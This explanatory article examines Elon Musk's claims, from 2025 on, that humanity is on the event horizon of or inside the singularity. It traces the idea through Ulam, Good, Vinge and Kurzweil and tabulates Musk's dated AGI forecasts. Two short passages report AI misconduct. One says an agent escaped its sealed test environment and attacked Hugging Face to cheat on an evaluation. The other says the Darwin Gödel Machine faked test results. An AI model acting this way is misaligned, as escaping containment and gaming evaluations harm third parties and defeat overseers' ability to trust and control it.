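# Elon Musk's 2025 claim that humanity is "on the event horizon of the singularity"

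## What Musk said in 2025, and how he repeated it

In late February 2025, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted a single sentence on X, the social network he owns: "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that earlier experience no longer guides us, though definitions vary. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing, not even light, can escape. Musk did not explain why he combined the two terms or what he meant by it. In June 2025 he told an audience of students that humanity was at a very early stage of "the intelligence big bang", and during 2026 he announced several times that the singularity had arrived.

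Musk was himself involved in the AI industry. According to *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023), he sat on the first board of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, left it in 2018, and was an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind. In July 2023 he announced his own company, xAI, whose stated aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Its main product is the chatbot Grok, which also posts on X. The company has since become the AI division of SpaceX.

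Musk's statements about AI repeatedly use two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, but Musk typically uses the term to mean technology smarter than the smartest human, according to Molla in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

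### The post of February 2025

Musk most likely posted the claim on Sunday, 23 February 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* gives the wording and places the post on a Sunday. D'Monte (2025), in *Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?*, quoted the same words in the Indian business daily Mint on Tuesday, 25 February, and the Sunday before that was the 23rd. However, a press explainer, which the blog Prophecy Update reposted on 28 February as *AI Singularity Explained And What It Means* (2025), places Musk's statement on Monday. Time zones may explain the difference, since Sunday evening in the United States is already Monday in Europe and Asia, but none of the three accounts gives an hour. All the coverage concerns one post, and there is no sign of a second with the same words.

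It is unknown what prompted the sentence, as the accounts quote no thread around it and no message to which Musk was replying. He wrote it less than a week after his company launched a new model, Grok 3. On 13 February he had spoken by video link to the World Government Summit in Dubai, where, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025), he praised the coming model as better than anything then on the market. "At times I think Grok 3 is scary smart," he said. The release came sooner than he had suggested, and readers of the technology site Slashdot were already arguing about it on 18 February, under the headline *xAI Releases Its Latest Flagship Model, Grok 3* (2025). Musk does not connect the sentence to the launch in the words the coverage quotes, though it would be natural to do so.

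Musk was also then a close adviser to President Donald Trump, so anything he wrote about AI could be taken as a political signal. The Washington Examiner contrasted his post with a recent speech by Vice President JD Vance at an international AI summit, in which Vance complained that such gatherings were often "too risk-averse". The contrast holds only if Musk meant his post as a warning.

### How the press read it

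Most of the coverage treated the post as a warning. The Examiner called it a "big warning" in its headline, and Blaze Media titled its piece *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained* (2025). The explainer on Prophecy Update described Musk as sounding the alarm "once again". D'Monte was more reserved, asking whether AI was on the cusp of a singularity "if Elon Musk is to be believed".

Musk's nine-word post contains no warning, and the outlets that read one into it drew on his older remarks. The Examiner cited a 2023 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, in which Musk said of AI that "it has the potential of civilizational destruction" and argued for government oversight before something terrible happened. The explainer cited a 2024 appearance at the Abundance 360 summit in Silicon Valley, where he said that after superintelligence arrives "there’s some chance it will end humanity".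 Musk did say these things, and a reader who knew them had some reason to see dread in the new post. But the post could express either dread or admiration, since ten days earlier Musk had used "scary" as a compliment to his own chatbot.

The post does not define the singularity either, and the coverage was less careful on this point. The Examiner wrote that, for Musk, the singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but did not cite him saying so. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, whose programme the Blaze Media piece summarises, also told his audience how Musk "defines the singularity", then gave a fuller version in which AI passes from general intelligence to superintelligence and society changes rapidly and unpredictably. D'Monte's article in Mint did not attribute a definition to Musk. It described the singularity as the moment AI overtakes people and sets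 off rapid, unpredictable technological growth, and treated it as another name for AGI. The reposted explainer described machines that improve themselves without human help and escape human control.

These are different claims. An AI could outscore every human on tests of reasoning without rewriting its own code, and a self-improving system could still be under human control. Readers of the Examiner would have come away with a different idea of what Musk had announced than readers of the explainer.

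Beck also took the black hole literally. He said the event horizon is the lip of the hole, the last place where one might think of turning the ship around. Past it comes "spaghettification", the stretching and shredding of whatever falls in. His retelling shows how much of the alarm came from the image of a black hole rather than from the idea that AI would soon be very capable.

### "The intelligence big bang"

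The second phrase has a clearer origin. Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in start-ups, held a free conference for AI students in San Francisco on 16 and 17 June 2025. In its announcement, *Join us at AI Startup School*, the firm promised 2,000 of the top computer science students and recent graduates, and listed Musk among the speakers, along with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *YC's First AI Startup School*, a newsletter account by fedecarg, quotes Musk as saying "We’re at the very early stage of the intelligence big bang".

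A Chinese translation of the talk, Roger's Note's *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025), opens with the same statement, before the music, the applause and the host's welcome. This suggests that the video's editors took the line from later in the conversation as a teaser. Musk then says that a civilisation living on several planets would probably last longer and that digital superintelligence is very close, and he gives a date for that forecast.

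A similar line has been linked to the launch of the next model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. *The “Intelligence Big Bang” Is Here*, an article on the site MoneyOval, credits Musk with the view that people are living through an intelligence big bang and that no time in history has been more interesting. The link to the launch is unconfirmed. Hetzner's (2025) Fortune report on that evening, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, includes other sweeping statements by Musk but not this one. Musk called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". He found the speed of progress "a little terrifying", thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, and added that even if it were not, "I’d at least like to be alive to see it happen".

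The big-bang phrase is documented in spoken remarks from June 2025, not as a companion to the February post, and no post on X containing it has come to light. Musk's remarks at the Grok 4 launch are also relevant to interpreting the February post, because he expressed fear and enthusiasm about his own product within a few minutes of each other.

### The series from 2017 to November 2026

Musk had used the word "singularity" long before 2025. In October 2017 he joked in a reply on Twitter that the singularity was "coming soon". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, traces the habit back to that year in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Musk's February 2025 post was more serious in tone.

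By January 2026 Musk was describing the singularity as already under way. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he had said "we have entered the technological singularity" on Moonshots, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The same report covered xAI's newly closed $20 billion funding round. The extracts that accompany a transcript, StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, have a shorter version: "I call AI and robotics the supersonic tsunami. We're in the singularity." LaPresse also quotes him calling the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". If those are his words, they are the closest he came to explaining the image he had used eleven months before. But the agency's English is polished enough to suggest a paraphrase, so the quotation is weak evidence.

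A few weeks later Musk brought up the singularity again, this time in response to a post about Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026. Its members are AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and in this case exchange messages with one another. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reports that Karpathy had written about it with some amazement and that Musk responded on 31 January: "Just the very early stages of the singularity." He also answered "Yeah" when the investor Bill Lee wrote that "We're in the singularity". The first reply repeats the wording of the June 2025 talk almost exactly, with "singularity" in place of "intelligence big bang", so Musk seems to use the two expressions interchangeably. Fortune's headline again described him as warning, although the reply is no more of a warning than the post of the previous February.

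Other executives were using the word by the summer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models alarmed many people when it broke out of its sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. On 22 July Musk wrote, "We are in the Singularity."

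Accounts differ on how much of an argument Musk made. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk himself cited several events, including AI systems hacking outside computers and solving open problems in mathematics. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Musk's five words were a reply to another user's post about recent advances, including the attack on Hugging Face. On this account, he endorsed someone else's list and gave no reasons of his own. That would match his other statements on X in 2026, most of which are brief replies.

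Altman made a similar claim within days, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast published on the weekend of 25 July. Marcus replied that Altman was copying Musk, and that as far as he knew none of these executives had ever defined the word. The podcast remark about a point of no return is a partial exception, if LaPresse reported it accurately. It describes the process as irreversible but doesn't explain how anyone could tell that it had begun.

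The official term for AI changed before Musk's last group of statements. In early October 2026, Musk said that SpaceX's AI division would be renamed SpaceXSI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, explains that Trump had ordered that AI be called "super intelligence". On 22 November, Musk posted on X, as reproduced by Mark (2026) in *Elon Musk*: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He used the order's two-word spelling. Under the new official usage, any AI product is "super intelligence", so its arrival would not be news. The word "unequivocal" suggests that Musk meant the older, stronger sense, though he did not say which system he had in mind.

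The occasion for that post is less well documented than its wording. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum entry by srmanuel (2026), relays a report from the news site The Ticker that Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who now talks and writes about AI risk. According to the same report, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day in a post about version 15 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, because of a claimed 25-fold gain in safety. If the report is right, he used the word on the same day for both superintelligence and a software update from his own company.

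In November, a video spreading on X charted how quickly people, and lately machines, have solved mathematical problems since 1880. It covered 333 problems, 149 of them solved in 2026, and its author asked whether the singularity had come. Musk answered "Yes" on 28 November, at least the fifth time since January that he had announced that the singularity had begun. *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), published by RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, embeds his reply.

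## What "on the event horizon of the singularity" can mean

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without limit. Physicists use it for the place inside a black hole where their equations break down. Writers on technology borrowed the word from both fields and applied it to several ideas.

### Where the idea comes from

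The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not make clear which of them chose the word, though later writers usually credit von Neumann. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in his account of the conversation.

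In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in a passage that Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes at length. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this passage, Good assumed that machines would get better at design at least as fast as design got harder.

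Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". In 1983 he compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In his 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, he argued that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity and that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches. He thought such intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge also foresaw minds creating still more intelligent minds ever faster, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace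 as the event approached, but thought the trigger would still be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a period rather than an event: a future time of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He compared its effect on human institutions to a black hole's effect on matter accelerating towards its event horizon. He also wrote that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", twenty years before Musk placed humanity at a very early stage of the intelligence big bang.

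The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools. He associated "accelerating change" with Kurzweil, the "intelligence explosion" with Good and himself, and the "event horizon" with Vinge, who held that people cannot foresee what minds greater than theirs will do. The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Forecasting 2099 from smooth curves contradicts the claim that the future is unpredictable, and if smarter minds speed up their own improvement, a curve fitted to human research will rise too slowly. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three together into "Singularity paste". In his scheme, Musk's phrase belongs with Vinge's idea of unpredictability, although Musk has reportedly explained it differently since.

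### Four readings of Musk's sentence

The 2025 post could mean that AI is about to surpass humans, that AI is starting to improve itself, that the future has become unpredictable, or that nobody can stop the process any longer.

As a claim about surpassing humans, the sentence is a forecast. It is true if an AI outdoes the best humans at practically every intellectual task soon after February 2025. Nobody could check that at the time, and "soon" is too vague to test unless the speaker gives a date. Surpassing humans is also hard to measure. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything", so excelling at coding or mathematical proofs would not be enough. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, reject the comparison altogether because there is "no single ladder that humans and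 machines are climbing". Their objection matters as long as AI leads at some tasks and trails at others, but it goes too far, since an AI that beat every person at every task would have surpassed them on any measure.

People inside the AI companies could have partly checked in 2025 whether AI was starting to improve itself. In a weak sense it already was, because programmers were using AI to write software for building AI. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that using tools to make better tools was "as old as the flint and iron age". In the stronger sense, the improvement must sustain itself. Yudkowsky expressed this condition as a number: each improvement must on average trigger more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If the number is above one,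 the process continues until something else stops it. The stronger claim is false if the number stays below one, or if people still have to supply the essential ideas. A laboratory with good records of its own research could have tried to estimate the number, but Musk's post contains no estimate.

To test the claim that the future had become unpredictable, forecasters would have to record their predictions and later find that methods which used to work had stopped working. If forecasts from 2025 proved about as accurate as older ones, the claim was false. Yudkowsky illustrates Vinge's argument with chess: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, one must play at its level. But a spectator can still predict that the computer will win. Musk's own predictions also fit this reading badly. He puts dates on AI milestones, and in January 2026 he told the Moonshots podcast to expect "universal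 high income and social unrest", calling this "my prediction", according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2026).

On the irreversibility reading, Musk's claim is true if people can no longer halt the development of ever more capable AI. A successful halt would refute it, but continued development would not prove it, because people may be able to stop and choose not to. Gary Marcus takes that view in The Week, saying that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. Vinge expected a shutdown to fail. He argued that even if every government feared the outcome, the military and economic advantage of each advance was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. His argument is about how competitors will act, rather than what people are able to do, which is Marcus's subject. Observation could not have settled either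 question in February 2025.

### The point of no return

In January 2026 the news agency LaPresse quoted Musk as comparing the singularity to a point of no return. If the quotation is accurate, it supports reading his phrase as a claim about irreversibility. But the agency's summary of his view also includes AI that surpasses human intelligence and accelerates exponentially, so his explanation combines several readings.

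The opening of the Moonshots interview gives little support for reading the phrase as a point of no return. The closest remark there is Diamandis's "there's no on, off, switch", in StationLM's transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. Musk uses a gravitational image early in the conversation, but he is talking about harnessing the sun's energy, which he compares to a gravity well that civilisation has to escape. The source for the point-of-no-return wording is LaPresse's report.

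Taken literally, the February post places the singularity in the future, because a black hole's singularity lies inside its horizon. Aaronson explains in *The event horizon’s involved, but the singularity is committed* that a horizon bends the paths of light so that none leads out, and since a path cannot just stop, it must either continue forever or end at a singularity. Anyone on the horizon therefore has the singularity ahead and cannot avoid it. The "intelligence big bang" reverses the order, because in cosmology the singularity comes at the beginning and the universe has been expanding since.

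A traveller could cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing, because the stretching that worried Glenn Beck is weaker at the horizon of a heavier hole. At the horizon of a hole as heavy as the Sun, the pull on a two-metre traveller's feet would exceed the pull on the head by about two billion times Earth's gravity. At the horizon of the hole in the centre of the Milky Way, which is about four million times heavier, the difference would be about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Physicists define the horizon as the boundary of the region from which light will never escape, so matter that falls in later can help determine whether a traveller has already crossed it. Similarly, whether people have lost the ability to stop AI depends partly on what they do next.

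The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the comparison to AI in remarks to Business Insider that The Week quotes. People who fall into a black hole "glide over the hole's event horizon" and are cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like that, nobody could tell from experience whether humanity stood on its event horizon, however momentous or ordinary life felt. Kelly makes a similar point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* with a story about cavemen at a campfire. One of them announces that they are talking, using words, and the others have no idea what he means.

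The best reply is that people could infer the crossing even if they could not feel it. An astronomer falling towards a black hole could calculate from its mass where the horizon lay, about three kilometres from the centre for every solar mass, and work out when she would cross it. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) defends the event-horizon metaphor on similar grounds, arguing that seeing past the horizon is difficult but people can still use their intelligence to infer what lies beyond. Musk could likewise have inferred the crossing from a theory or a trend. The weakness of this defence is that there is no accepted formula for calculating a point of no return from measurements of AI, as there is for locating a black hole's horizon. According to LaPresse, Musk offered a trend, saying that AI was growing "exponentially" thanks to better algorithms, chips and data.

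### Exponential growth and growth with a deadline

A quantity that grows exponentially keeps doubling in equal intervals, so its curve has no special point. Seth told Live Science that from any position on the curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He concluded that feeling we have reached a critical moment is not evidence that we have, and that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Kelly had made the same objection in his essay, arguing that a chart of accelerating progress drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

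In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil accepted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million transformed far more lives, though the curve had the same shape. This is a good answer on the surpassing reading, which depends on whether AI has reached a certain level. It doesn't help with the "knee of the curve", the point where, according to Kurzweil's 2005 book, growth turns explosive, because the knee moves when the graph's scale changes.

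An exponential also never becomes infinite. Its rate of growth is proportional to its size x, as in dx/dt = kx. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of the size, as in dx/dt = ax², x does become infinite at a finite date. This could describe AI research if a larger stock of AI both did more work and did it better. If x starts at x₀, the solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − ax₀t), which diverges when t = 1/(ax₀). Doubling from any size x takes 1/(2ax), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

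Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, approaches 24.

| Size compared with the start | Date with steady 12-month doublings | Date if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | month 12 | month 12 |
| 4 times | month 24 | month 18 |
| 8 times | month 36 | month 21 |
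| 16 times | month 48 | month 22.5 |
| 1,024 times | month 120 | month 23.98 |
| Infinite | never | month 24 |

Seth's objection does not apply to the last column. Somebody living through that kind of growth could see the doublings getting shorter and calculate the deadline, since the time left always equals the length of the doubling just completed. No real quantity would become infinite, though. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor expects a "resistive term" because "nothing works perfectly" and glitches and power failures will interrupt the growth. The deadline is best understood as the date by which the equation must have stopped being true, which is close to Vinge's idea of a point where models fail.

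The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the year-2000 rate, in fourteen years and then the same amount again in seven. Bess objects in *Appendix L* that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if one takes it literally and continues the series. If the intervals kept halving, the series would end in 2028. But Kurzweil's underlying rule was that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. Under that rule, successive portions of twenty years' progress take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the series never ends. Growth has a deadline only if the doubling times themselves shrink fast enough.

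Musk describes exponential growth. He used the word "exponential" in January 2026, and in another Moonshots interview that March he forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, according to the episode summary on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. The economy would then double about every three years on average, far faster than it does today, but steady growth at that rate would not become infinite at any date. In the same interview he said that AI was already improving itself, with people gradually leaving the loop. Such a process could make each doubling faster than the last, but only if each round of improvement sped up the next one enough, and neither of his growth claims includes figures that would show this.

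### Altman's "gentle singularity"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same image a few months after Musk, but placed humanity past the horizon rather than on it. In January 2025 he had posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". On 10 June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025).

Altman explained more than Musk did. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it differed from a system rewriting its own code without help. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) therefore took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. He cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that repeatedly edited its own code and raised its score on a programming test from 20% to 50% over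 80 generations. The experiment supports the self-improvement reading but not the idea that the change is irreversible. The researchers restricted the program's internet access and kept a complete record of its changes, which let them catch it faking test results.

Although Altman believes he has crossed an event horizon, the rest of his essay is surprisingly calm. He wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He anticipated Seth's objection: exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". Yet he also imagined AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. Speedups of tenfold and then 120-fold might bend that curve sharply upwards, so the gradual change he expected depends on how strong the feedback becomes.

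In Altman's use of the metaphor, people cannot go back after crossing the event horizon, but they can still influence the outcome. He wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term) and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Altman's reassuring tone and argued that things would not be fine by default.

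## Musk's dated forecasts of AI smarter than humans

Musk gives no date in his posts about the singularity, but he has made dated forecasts about AI since 2017. Most of them predict when AI will be smarter than any one person or when it will exceed the intelligence of all people combined.

### What Musk is forecasting

On 8 April 2024, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed Musk on X. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 and that its total "sentient compute" would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the answer at length. Musk had posted nearly the same pair of dates on X a month before (Inquirer Technology, 2024). He allowed slightly longer for AGI, in his usual sense of the term. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year,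 within two years", which set an outer limit of April 2026.

Musk described the all-humans threshold as an amount of computing in April 2024, but that October he spoke of AI doing "what all humans can do combined", which is a matter of ability. There is no agreed way to measure a brain's computing, but even if the world's AI chips exceeded all human brains on some measure, AI could still fail at much of what people do together. In a reply quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*, one X user called a later version of the forecast "Possibly true but meaningless", objecting that the summed intelligence of all mammals also exceeds that of all humans.

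Musk's nearer forecasts changed too. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding physical work, which requires "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. An AI could meet the 2024 forecast by being smarter than the cleverest person in most respects, but fail the 2026 one because it did some long office task worse than a competent bookkeeper.

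### The dates

Musk made the first forecast in reply to a New Scientist headline. In a survey, more than 350 AI researchers had estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030*. Researchers in Asia expected this in 30 years on average, and those in North America in 74. Musk's range of 13 to 23 years was shorter than either. Chirinos (2022), in *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*, quotes his reason: "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential."

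In July 2020, Musk told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" within five years, as The Independent reported. He expected things to get "unstable or weird" by then, but not disastrous, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2020). In 2022 he tweeted a forecast to Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, and The Next Web quoted it in *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024) covers the forecast he made in October 2024 at an investment conference in Riyadh.

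At the Y Combinator event in June 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive the next year "for sure". Founderboat's *AI superintelligence, first principles thinking, and the future of civilization* has a weaker version, "could arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026", but its quotations seem to be paraphrased.

In September 2025 Musk wrote that xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5" and that he had never thought so before. The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI*, presented that chance as a certainty. On 18 October he put the probability at "10% and rising", according to TeslaMagz, which also quotes him as saying that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless "indistinguishable from AGI" is a much lower bar than AGI, because a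 10% probability implies that he expected Grok 5 to fall short of AGI. Molla notes that in December he said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026.

Musk's best-documented forecast of 2026 is from Davos, because the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Earlier that January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030, with AGI due that same year. He repeated the forecast about all humans combined in a reply to Peter Diamandis, probably in June, since Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026) covered a new prediction around the 23rd. He repeated it to The Economist in July. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, reports that he also saw no way "to really stop this incredible momentum of AI and robots". This remark is stronger evidence that Musk believes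 the process is irreversible than the LaPresse quotation is, though he added that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one.

Musk made the last forecast in reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timeline "conservative", according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta notes that to "beat" a field could mean different things.

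| Date | Wording | Threshold | Deadline | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo" | AI beats people at every task | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| July 2020 | "less than five years from now" | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Passed |
| May 2022 | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year" | Single human | End of 2025 | Passed |
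| April 2024 | "in 5 years" | All humans | April 2029 | Open |
| October 2024 | Within the next year or two | Anything a human can do | October 2026 at the latest | Passed |
| October 2024 | "probably three years from that point" | All humans | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open |
| June 2025 | That year or, failing that, the next "for sure" | Superintelligence | End of 2026 | Open |
| October 2025 | "10% and rising" | Grok 5 is AGI | Release of Grok 5 | Open |
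| January 2026 (Davos) | "by the end of this year", "no later than next year" | Single human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| January 2026 (Davos) | "by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now" | All humans | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| June 2026 | "in 4 or 5 years" | All humans | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | "in about and around five years" | All humans | Mid-2031 | Open |
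| 31 August 2026 | "at a superhuman level by the end of next year" | Anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | "by the end of next year or maybe 2028, at the latest" | All fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

### How far the deadlines have moved

Between 2017 and 2024, Musk moved his date forward from the 2030s to the end of 2025, though not steadily. His 2020 forecast already pointed to mid-2025, but in 2022 he said only that he would be surprised if AGI had not come by 2029. That statement is much more cautious than the 2020 forecast but doesn't contradict it, because 2029 was an outer limit.

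Since April 2024, Musk's forecast has moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 and then to 2027 or 2028. Mehta gives these dates but writes in the same article that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking" and that Musk brought the date closer again at Davos.

Musk's nearer deadline moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 in the about 29 months between the interview with Tangen and the post of 31 August 2026. It slipped 24 months in 29, or about ten months a year. Marcus makes the same comparison and says that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date". But the two deadlines are for different claims, "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital".

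Musk described the threshold in almost the same words in April 2024 and at Davos, so comparing those two forecasts avoids the problem. Over the 21 months between them, the deadline slipped by 12 months using his earlier Davos date, or 24 using his later one. That is about seven to fourteen months a year, a range that includes the first estimate.

Musk's forecast date has slipped by about ten months a year, slightly less than the twelve that would keep it equally far away, so the wait has shrunk from nearly 21 months in April 2024 to 16 in August 2026. If it kept shrinking at that pace, it would reach zero in about 2034, within the range Musk gave in 2017. But two data points are too few to establish a trend, so 2034 should not be treated as a forecast.

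Musk's forecast date for AI smarter than all humans has hardly come closer. In April 2024 he put it five years away, which gives April 2029. In July 2026 he put it about five years away again, which gives July 2031, so the date slipped about 27 months in 27 months. The lower of the two figures in his June 2026 post, four years, gives June 2030. That is a smaller slip of 14 months in 26, or between six and seven months a year.

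### Which forecasts have failed

Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 failed by his own account. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, which implies that he thought it had not reached that point by the end of 2025. Because this is his own judgment, no separate definition of "smarter" is needed to conclude that the forecast failed. His 2020 forecast of vastly smarter AI by mid-2025 failed for the same reason.

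The October 2024 forecast, that AI would do anything a human can do within a year or two, expired about five weeks ago. It failed if "anything" includes physical work. At Davos, Musk said Tesla's humanoid robots were doing simple tasks in a factory, and he expected by the end of 2027 to sell the public a robot that would do almost anything its owner asked. His forecast of AGI by April 2026 at the latest is harder to judge from his own words, because he made no clear statement about AGI that spring. Molla wrote the month before that deadline that "We're not there yet".

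The next deadline is 31 December 2026, for both the earlier Davos date and the "for sure" forecast of June 2025. Musk could already count the June forecast as met, because he announced on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived. In September, however, he still expected AI to need until the end of 2027 or 2028 to beat humans in all fields, which a superintelligence in the usual sense would already do. Either he changed his mind within two months or he was using a weaker definition of superintelligence in November.

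### The hardware argument

To explain his April 2024 dates, Musk told Tangen that the computers coming online for AI were increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", if not every six to nine months, and that there were software breakthroughs as well. According to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*, the forecast depended on supplies of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand.

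Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This estimate is comparable to Musk's because he was talking about computers coming online, not the total already installed. In 2023 the growth had been roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Musk's tenfold figure was therefore too high even for 2023, before growth slowed.

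Over the 27 months from April 2024 to July 2026, tenfold growth a year would have multiplied the capacity coming online by almost 180, and tenfold growth every nine months would have multiplied it by 1,000. Growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by about eight. The capacity took about nine months to double.

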